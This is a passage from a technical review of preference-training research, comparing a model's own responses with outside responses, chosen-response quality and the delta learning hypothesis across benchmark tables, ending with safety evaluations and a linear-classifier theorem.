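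The three main models had received different amounts of post-training. Meta had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Zephyr checkpoint was Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. Microsoft's Phi-2 had no post-training, so Sun and colleagues first gave it one pass of SFT on UltraChat.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The benchmark has 805 prompts, and a GPT-4 model judges each answer against a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote.

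| Responses used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (SFT only) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Others' | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Others', then others' | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Others', then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then others' | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama 3 gained more from its own responses at every step. After a first round on UltraFeedback's responses, a second round on them added 0.1 points, while a round on its own responses added 12.8. Zephyr did better with UltraFeedback's responses at first, but after one round on them, it gained four times as much from its own responses as from a second round on UltraFeedback's. Zephyr reached 33.28% when trained on UltraFeedback's responses and then its own, compared with 22.22% in the reverse order. One reason may be that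 in the better order, Zephyr's own responses came from a checkpoint that had already improved.

Phi-2 did better with other models' responses throughout, but only slightly. If each comparison counts as a win or a loss, a win rate near 5% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 0.16-point rise is therefore well within sampling error, and even the 1.6-point fall is weak evidence.

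One sample answer suggests why Zephyr had so little to learn from its own responses at first. Asked to complete a sentence about a woman wearing a "____ dress", the SFT checkpoint answered "Red". After a round of training on UltraFeedback's responses and another on its own, it gave ten options with example sentences. When a model answers in one word, both of its samples are likely to be that short, and the model cannot learn from a label on that pair what a fuller answer looks like. The first round on UltraFeedback raised the average length of Zephyr's answers from 824 to 1,903 characters, while a round on its own responses raised it to 1,278. Even after the length correction, longer answers can score higher because they are better.

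Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more models after SFT on UltraChat. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 5.41% and reached 7.24% with other models' responses and 4.85% with its own. Its best result, 9.27%, came from two rounds on others' responses. Pythia-6.9B started at 1.81% and fell in the first round to 1.28% with others' responses and 1.02% with its own. Others' responses gave the higher score from every checkpoint of both models, but Pythia's results are weak evidence because its lowest and highest scores are only about 14 wins apart.

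### Zephyr trained on Llama 3's responses

UltraFeedback's pairs differ from a model's own pairs in two ways. Other models wrote the responses, and the two responses in a pair usually come from different models, often of unequal ability. To separate these differences, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write both responses to each prompt, labelled the pairs with PairRM and trained Zephyr on them. The table shows the change in Zephyr's length-controlled win rate, in points.

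| Who wrote both responses | Starting from SFT | Starting after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool of models | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.58 | +12.51 |

Starting from the SFT checkpoint, Zephyr gained almost exactly as much from Llama 3's responses as from its own. It gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's pairs as from Llama 3's. If a difference in pretraining made responses hard to learn from, both Llama 3's and UltraFeedback's should have worked worse than Zephyr's own. Quality does not explain UltraFeedback's advantage over Llama 3 either, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama 3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.84% of the time after length correction.

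In each of Llama 3's pairs, as in each of Zephyr's, a single model wrote both responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model at this stage needs diverse pairs. They measure diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. During training, this difference fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback's pairs and stayed near zero for Llama 3's. But responses from two models of unequal ability also differ more in quality, and this measure does not separate diversity from a larger difference in quality.

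After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's length-corrected win rate rose 4 points more with its own responses than with Llama 3's. This is the experiment's best evidence that using another model family's responses is itself a disadvantage. However, the difference disappears without the length correction, with a win rate of 36.85% after training on Zephyr's own responses and 37.03% after training on Llama 3's.

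### The two-stage account and its test

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely writes a response that the judge would rate highly, so it learns more about what the judge favors from varied outside pairs than from its own samples. In the second, called preference fine-tuning, the model already writes good responses and gains more from comparisons between high-quality responses. On this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after one round on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never reached it.

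To find out which stage a model is in, they first define an ideal distribution of responses $\pi_G$ by

$$P^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

where $P^*$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the judge prefers one response to another three times out of four, $\pi_G$ gives it three times the probability. This is the closed-form optimum behind DPO with $\beta$ at 1 and a reference policy that treats all responses as equally likely. The better training data, they argue, comes from whichever source is closer to $\pi_G$, the current model or the outside pool.

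Nobody can compute those distances directly, so Sun and colleagues compare rankings instead. They take one response from the model and one from the pool, and check whether each source assigns the higher probability to the response the judge prefers. They assume that each source assigns the higher probability to its own response. The model's ranking then matches the judge's exactly when the judge prefers the model's response, so they don't need to compute any probabilities. They tested this assumption for the model and found that, across nine checkpoints, the current model gave its own response the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons. They could not test it for the pool, because a pool of 17 models has no single probability to compute.

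The resulting test is simple:

1. Take 2,000 prompts that were not used for training, and have the current model write two responses to each.
2. Take the two UltraFeedback responses to the same prompt and compare each of the model's responses with each of them, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. Let the preference model decide each comparison, and compute the share that the model's own responses win.
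4. If the share is above 0.5, train on the model's own responses. If it is below 0.5, train on the outside ones.

A caption in the paper defines the score as the share won by the outside responses, which contradicts both the algorithm and the reported values. The test uses about 3% of the computation of one DPO pass over the full dataset.

| Checkpoint tested | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
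|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| After a round on others' responses | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| After a round on its own responses | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

With DPO, the score identified the better data at 14 of the 15 checkpoints, if the smaller loss counts as better for Pythia. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its score of 0.58 favored its own responses, but they added only 5.5 points, while UltraFeedback's added 8.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo judged them against UltraFeedback's chosen responses. PairRM's comparisons also included the rejected responses, so a model can score above 0.5 by beating those, even when the chosen responses are better than its own.

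The second error came when they replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, a method whose loss stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama 3 had a score of 0.66, but training on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%. A second round on UltraFeedback instead left it at 28.18%. They saw no such collapse with DPO and suggest the difference between the two methods is responsible. The score was right in the other eight SLiC-HF cases, though in one by only 0.09 points.

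The test essentially compares quality and does not account for pretraining, tokenizer or model family. In terms of coverage, it is a quick way to guess which source better represents what a good policy would write. The result depends on the judge and the outside dataset as well as the model, and Sun and colleagues note that the same model can be in one stage for one dataset and in the other stage for another. The newest models in UltraFeedback's pool date from 2023, so a model that beats them comfortably may still have a lot to learn from a stronger pool.

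### Different tasks, and a mixture of both sources

The averages may hide differences between tasks. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, expected a model's own responses to help mainly where an answer is objectively right or wrong. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, once on its own responses and once on UltraFeedback's, and labeled both sets with Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They then used GPT-4o mini to sort the AlpacaEval 2 prompts into 16 categories.

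The model's win rate was higher after training on its own responses than on other models' responses in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but lower in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Longer answers did not account for the pattern. It is plausible that a model benefits from seeing its own mistakes when a problem has one right answer, and from seeing other styles when it has many good ones. But none of these differences is convincing by itself, because the benchmark averages only about 50 prompts per category, and with 50 prompts the standard error of a 30% win rate is about 6 points.

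Li and Khashabi then tried a simple mixture, called SimpleMix, in which half the pairs come from the model and half from the outside dataset, with the total number of pairs unchanged. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Besides UltraFeedback, they used HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset whose responses come mainly from Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mixtral. The figures are again length-controlled win rates in percent.

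| Responses used for training | Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Others' | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| Own | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| Half of each | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

The mixture performed best in all four settings. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points over using one source, but this figure matches the average for the Tülu model alone, and the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 3.0 points. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks, which test knowledge, common sense and instruction-following, but it led the better single source by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. The InCo-DPO paper reports a similar benefit from combining the two sources within a response, using Mistral, Llama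 3 and Gemma 2 models.

Li and Khashabi tested whether outside responses might help by adding variety, by trying to get the same variety from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, and separately asked the model for a response unlike its earlier ones. Neither method matched the mixture's win rate of 29.41%. Sampling at temperature 1 led to a win rate of 26.94%, temperature 3 to 26.18%, and the explicit request to 21.41%. The reward model gave the more varied responses lower scores. This qualifies Sun and colleagues' account, because variety seems to help only if some of the varied responses are good.

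They also compared several ways of choosing a subset of UltraFeedback for the same model. Keeping the pairs that the reward model scored highest worked better than keeping the pairs that the model itself found most probable, those with a large difference in quality, or those with dissimilar responses. This held at every subset size except the largest, which was half the dataset. If distribution mismatch were the main problem with borrowed data, keeping the most probable pairs should have worked best. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of on-policy data improved on the plain mixture.

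### How good the chosen response is

Pan and colleagues argued from theory that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can teach, and tested this on the same Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from the original dataset, Tülu 3's version of it and Mistral models. The Skywork reward model ranked the five from best to worst. One set of runs always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one, while the other always chose the best response and varied the rejected one. Before DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

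| Rank of the response that varies | Win rate when it is chosen over the worst | Win rate when it is rejected in favor of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | – |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9 points. The same pattern appeared, with smaller effects, on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public dataset of conversations.

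Improving the chosen response also widens its gap to the worst response, so these runs alone cannot show which of the two changes helped. Pan and colleagues therefore built datasets that varied one and held the other fixed. Raising the average reward of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98, with the average reward gap held at about 3.5, increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54, with the chosen responses held fixed, increased it only from 31.6% to 33.0%. For this model and these datasets, the quality of the chosen response mattered more than the size of the gap.

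In a related experiment by Pan and colleagues, continued SFT on the best responses brought the model to 35.8%. DPO with the same responses as chosen and the model's own responses as rejected brought it to 37.6%. This suggests that most of the benefit of the outside responses in this setup came from imitating better answers, which a model can do even if it was unlikely to write them itself.

A small amount of on-policy data still helped. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues had the model write eight responses and kept the one with the highest reward. If that response scored higher than the dataset's chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response. Each altered pair therefore compares the best of the model's own responses with the dataset's original chosen response.

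Altering 10% of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the dataset's chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Altering 20% gave almost the same results. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 80.8% to 82.2% in the runs with good responses, which fits Li and Khashabi's finding about mathematics. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

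These results conflict with a finding by Tang and colleagues, who trained small T5 models and found that better responses helped little. They had a well-trained model write both responses in every pair, and a copy of the starting model trained on those pairs improved only slightly. The results may differ because of how the pairs were made. Pan and colleagues usually paired responses of clearly different quality, whereas two samples from one strong model may both be good, so comparing them provides little information.

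### Whether pretraining explains the differences

In Sun and colleagues' first-round results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more from its own responses, while the Zephyr checkpoint, a Mistral model, gained more from other models' responses. The two models had different pretraining, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct also had far more post-training and three times the initial win rate. Any of these differences could explain why it gained more from its own responses, so the experiment cannot show that Llama models in general learn best from themselves and Mistral models from others.

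Two of their other results count against pretraining as the main cause. Zephyr initially did better with others' responses, but this reversed after one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, though its pretraining had not changed. The four models with SFT only (Zephyr, Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia) come from different families, yet all did better, or in Pythia's case less badly, with others' responses in the first round. The only model that did better with its own responses in that round was also the only one that had been through reinforcement learning. The experiments lack a Llama 3 base model with the same UltraChat SFT as the others.

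Li and Khashabi come closer to such a comparison, since both of their models start from Llama 3.1 8B and differ in post-training. The Tülu model did slightly better with its own responses on both datasets, and the Instruct model did so only on HelpSteer2, though the two sources differed by less than a point in every setting. If the stage of post-training decided which responses work best, the Tülu model should have gained more from others' responses and the Instruct model more from its own, so stage alone does not predict the outcome either. Tülu 3's developers used a mix of public SFT datasets instead of UltraChat alone, so their checkpoint may have written better responses than Zephyr at a similar stage. Li and Khashabi did not run the boundary test that could show this.

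The details of training may matter as much as who wrote the responses. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 6.3 points higher after the first round with its own responses than with UltraFeedback's. Li and Khashabi found a 0.6-point difference in the other direction for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li and Khashabi used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which holds the policy closer to its reference than Sun and colleagues' 0.01, and they labeled the pairs with a much larger model. Nobody has tested which of these differences in training explains the different results.

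Distribution mismatch can also arise without any difference in pretraining. Tang and colleagues saved every response pair that a model generated while training on its own responses, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the same pairs in random order. On three of four tasks, the copy performed much worse than the original and little better than a model trained on the ordinary fixed dataset. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which suggests that the model can learn from slightly outdated responses but not as well from those generated much earlier or later in training. A drop in performance with another family's responses therefore does not show that pretraining caused it, since responses from the model's own lineage can produce a similar drop.

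### Automatic judges

Guo and colleagues used human raters, but the other studies used language models to judge the results. In the 2025 experiments, models also supplied the training labels. Relying on models in these ways could bias comparisons between sources of responses. About 24% of UltraFeedback's prompts have a GPT-4 response, so a model trained on UltraFeedback's responses learns partly from GPT-4's style. AlpacaEval 2 then uses a GPT-4 model to compare that model's answers with GPT-4's. Some of the benefit of UltraFeedback's responses may therefore come from their similarity to the judge's style, although this cannot explain why Llama 3 gained so little from them.

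The scores also depend on how a model generates its answers. The Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint has a length-controlled win rate of 8.5% in Li and Khashabi's paper and 12.7% in Pan and colleagues'. Li and Khashabi always took the most probable next token, while Pan and colleagues used a sampling method that tracks three candidate answers at once. The difference of about 4 points is larger than any gap between a model's own responses and others' in Li and Khashabi's overall results, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

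The effects are much smaller on tests with checkable answers. In Pan and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback, improving the chosen responses from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 10.7 points, but raised accuracy by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 3.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

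## Experiments with pairs written by weaker models of another family

Zephyr and the Tülu 3 checkpoint improved a lot by training on responses better than their own, but much of that gain could have come from imitation. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training models on pairs in which even the chosen response came from a weaker model. In their main experiment, a model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 gained an average of 6 points after training on pairs written by two small Qwen models.

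### The hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$, which can mean human preference or anything else a developer wants to increase. The delta learning hypothesis holds that, for a model $M$, there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_c)>\mu(x,y_r)$ that meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response $y_c$ is no better than what $M$ can already do, so SFT on it harms $M$ or at best does not help.
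2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair still improves $M$, and takes it beyond the utility of $y_c$.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a pair that does harm doesn't refute it, and a developer still has to find out which pairs work. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) had earlier transferred the alignment of a smaller, weaker model to a stronger one in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*. Their method uses the weaker model's probabilities before and after alignment, whereas Geng and colleagues needed only text.

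### Tests with Llama models

Geng and colleagues first filtered UltraFeedback, removing every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B, and left Vicuna-33B, rated 1091, as the best model. They then trained two stronger Llama 3 models on the remaining data, once with DPO on the pairs and once with SFT on the chosen responses alone. Average scores on eight benchmarks were as follows.

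| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the 8B model to imitate the responses lowered its score by 7.8 points, while training it on preference pairs that included the same responses raised its score by 0.6. However, the filter removed responses from strong models but kept GPT-4's labels. Each chosen response was the best of those remaining for its prompt, so it was probably better than the typical output of the model that wrote it.

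In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by defining utility as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings when a prompt asked for bolded sections. The researchers had the same model write responses with an exact number of headings and trained it on about 16,000 examples.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average afterwards |
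|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

When the preferred response in each pair had three headings and the other had two, training made the model write far more headings than any response in the data. Reversing the pairs lowered the number, and pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged, so the effect depended on the direction of the difference. The three-versus-two pairs set no limit on the number of headings, so the model took the preference too far and put nearly every word of some answers in bold.

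The third experiment used ordinary answers to 50,000 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones, so the 8B model was never trained on a response better than its own. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain would be weak evidence alone, but the drop with reversed pairs makes it more convincing.

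### Qwen pairs for a Llama-based model

The main experiment started from the Tülu 3 recipe. Its developers used a pool of models, including some with 70 billion parameters, to generate responses to about 271,000 prompts, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the responses. They then ran DPO on their SFT checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

Geng and colleagues kept the checkpoint and the prompts but replaced all the responses and labels. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the next smaller model in the family, wrote every rejected one. No judge compared them. In one pair, the problem is to find how many of 30 cupcakes remain after each person in a class takes one. The chosen response counts 24 pupils, a teacher and an aide, and correctly answers 4. The rejected response leaves out the two adults and answers 6.

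The average below covers 11 benchmarks. MATH is a second mathematics test, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The first three rows give the scores of the models that wrote the chosen responses.

| Model | Average | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | 39.6 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 18.7 |
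| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 41.6 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| After Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| After Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| After Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| After the original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

The Qwen 3B pairs matched the original data at a small fraction of the cost. The 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues and the Tülu 3 team both reported the best of several random seeds.

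Qwen 2.5 3B is only loosely "weaker" than the student. Its average is slightly higher than the student's, and it scores twice as high on MATH, so the student's gain on MATH need not involve extrapolation. IFEval gives clearer evidence of extrapolation, because the student started 7 points above Qwen 3B and gained another 7. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B give the clearest evidence, because that model scores 11.4 points below the student on average, yet its responses raised the student's average by 2.1 points.

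Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, report that SFT on responses from a weaker model, Llama 3.2 3B, lowered the student's GSM8K accuracy from 76.0% to 70.3%, and SFT on the 1B model's responses lowered it to 46.4%. DPO on the two sets of responses together instead raised it to 81.5%. The Qwen 3 pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 follow a similar recipe.

To test whether the recipe depended on the student, Geng and colleagues applied it to OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The Allen Institute for AI had pretrained that model's base separately from Llama and Qwen. Training on pairs that rank Qwen 3B's response above Qwen 1.5B's raised the student's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the preference data from OLMo 2's own recipe. The Qwen pairs thus helped two students with different pretraining by similar amounts.

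### Related models or better pairs

Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained 6.2 points from the Qwen 3B pairs and 3.9 from the Llama 3.2 pairs, the opposite of what would be expected if shared pretraining made responses easier to learn from. But the two sets of pairs also differ in quality. Qwen 3B is much better at mathematics than Llama 3B, and the rejected responses also came from different models. Shared pretraining could still help, but too little to make up for worse pairs. Separating the two effects would require pairs from both families with equally good chosen responses and equal gaps in quality between chosen and rejected responses.

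In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap. They built three sets of pairs from the GSM8K training questions and trained two students from different families, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, on each set. The gains are in points, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Pair | Qwen3-8B | Tülu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 1.7B | +2.2 | +2.6 |
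| DeepSeek-R1, 7B over 1.5B | +4.7 | +5.2 |

The pairs ranked in the same order for both students. The Llama pair was the least useful even for the Llama-based student, which suggests that the content of the pairs mattered more than whether they came from the student's own model family. The scores call for more caution than the comparison between pairs, because the paper puts Tülu's starting score on MATH at 78.2%, while Geng and colleagues measured 42.6% even after preference training.

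*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested more combinations, using five pairs drawn from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Four of the students share a family with at least one of the models that wrote the responses. Averaging these four students' results by family gives the following changes in benchmark score.

| Student | Pairs from its own family | Pairs from other families |
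|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.16 | +0.81 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +0.57 | +0.88 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | −0.42 | +0.53 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | −0.66 | +0.20 |

All four students did slightly worse with pairs from their own model family. The differences are small, the pairs again vary in quality, and models with the same family name may not share pretraining, since Qwen3 is two generations newer than Qwen1.5. Still, these results give little evidence that pairs from related models work better.

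### How large the quality delta must be

Geng and colleagues also varied the quality delta systematically. Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs in which a larger model's responses are preferred over a smaller one's. They built a dataset from each pair and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on each dataset. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each Qwen model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the delta is the difference between the two models' average scores.

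The student's benchmark average rose as the delta increased to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 dataset fell on the same curve. Its delta and that of the Qwen 3B over 1.5B pairs both exceed 0.55, which may explain why the two datasets worked equally well even though GPT-4o scored their chosen responses 4.44 and 3.98 on average. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model did worse than expected from their delta, probably because Qwen 1.5B was the only chosen model far weaker than the student.

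Two datasets paired a preferred response from the 72B model with a rejected one from the 32B or 14B model, and training on either made the student worse than before. Both responses in the pairs became less probable during training, a case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behavior. A developer who uses responses only from the best available models could run into this problem.

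Using a better model to write the chosen responses added little once that model was about as good as the student. DPO with chosen responses from a 3B model brought larger gains than SFT on responses from a 72B model, although Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from GPT-4o's answers and may have had little left to gain from more SFT.

Pan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same checkpoint, finding that the chosen response mattered more than the gap. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Pan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, and Geng and colleagues' own AlpacaEval 2 scores also vary widely, from 15.8 when Qwen 1.5B wrote the chosen responses to 36.1 when Qwen 3B did. The same change raised the GSM8K score only from 79.8 to 83.4. Pan and colleagues may also have studied only gaps that were already large enough, but this is hard to check because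 the two groups measured quality on different scales.

Labels based on model size are noisy, but the noise seems to do little harm. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs that ranked Qwen 3B's response over Qwen 1.5B's. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size-based labels.

It is less clear what the delta has to consist of. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*, using Nemotron-8B, which Nvidia derived from a Llama model. Pairs with chosen responses from s1-7B and rejected responses from s1-3B, two weaker models descended from Qwen, helped about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 that a program had checked for correct answers. SFT on s1-7B's responses made Nemotron-8B worse. Using stronger models to write the chosen responses, while s1-3B still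 wrote the rejected ones, barely changed Nemotron-8B's mathematics scores but steadily improved its science and coding.

In another test, Lee and colleagues had Nemotron-4B write all the responses and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised mathematics accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Every other combination also helped, including preferring wrong answers to right ones. This seems to conflict with Geng and colleagues' reversed controls, where preferring the worse response did harm. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, and a wrong answer could plausibly sometimes follow the better argument. Without a reversed control for reasoning quality, a general effect of the training could also explain the gains.

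### When one pair of models is not enough

Curci and colleagues could not reproduce the finding that such pairs work as well as judged data. Their baseline was the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which a language model had ranked responses from many models. It improved all six of the instruction-tuned models they tried, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. When they replaced the preferred responses with Qwen3-4B's and the rejected ones with Qwen3-0.6B's, three of the six improved and three got worse. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was designed for, gained 4.8 points from the original dataset. When the responses came from a single pair of models instead, it lost 0.1 points on average across five such pairs.

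Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as quality. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that contain some feature, such as bold text, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected model. If the two models write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature picks out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, one can tell from bold text alone which model wrote which response in a pair with 75% accuracy, however large the dataset. The student can then fit the labels by learning to favor or avoid bold text. In a varied pool of models, such habits would partly cancel out.

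The data contained shortcuts in length and formatting. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. On GSM8K questions, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated the responses of one pair of models. To test the remedy, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. Three of the four students gained more from this data than from the responses of a single pair of models (2.0 points against 0.8 for Gemma2-2B-IT, for example), but all four still did worse than when trained on the judged dataset. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences from a single pair's data and retrain, so the evidence that these differences caused the smaller gains is indirect.

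These results limit the practical reach of Geng and colleagues' recipe but do not refute it. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pair. Its chosen responses were on average slightly shorter than the rejected ones, so it may have contained fewer shortcuts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also found that pairing responses from two ZeroSearch models, which had learned to search the web in simulation, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

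### Safety evaluations

Geng and colleagues ran their Tülu models on six safety benchmarks. Three measure refusal of unsafe requests, and three measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying with such requests. Higher scores are better on all six.

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
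| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

Refusal of plain requests hardly changed, but resistance to jailbreaks fell with every dataset. The pair that improved general benchmark scores the most also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B resists jailbreaks less well than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, so a label that favors the larger model favors the less robust one. Developers who use size as a proxy for quality need to check that the larger model is also safer.

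That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 to 74.4), and training on their pairs still lowered the student's score by 8 points. The original Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o's labels, lowered it by 11. Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the prompts, which all the datasets share. If few prompts lead to responses that differ in safety, little in the pairs trains the student to keep resisting jailbreaks while the rest of its behavior changes.

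### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where the student and both teachers are linear classifiers. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a classifier with parameters $\theta$ sorts it into one of two classes by the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. The correct classifier is $\theta^*$, and a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The theorem requires $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$, but both can be below $\alpha_0$.

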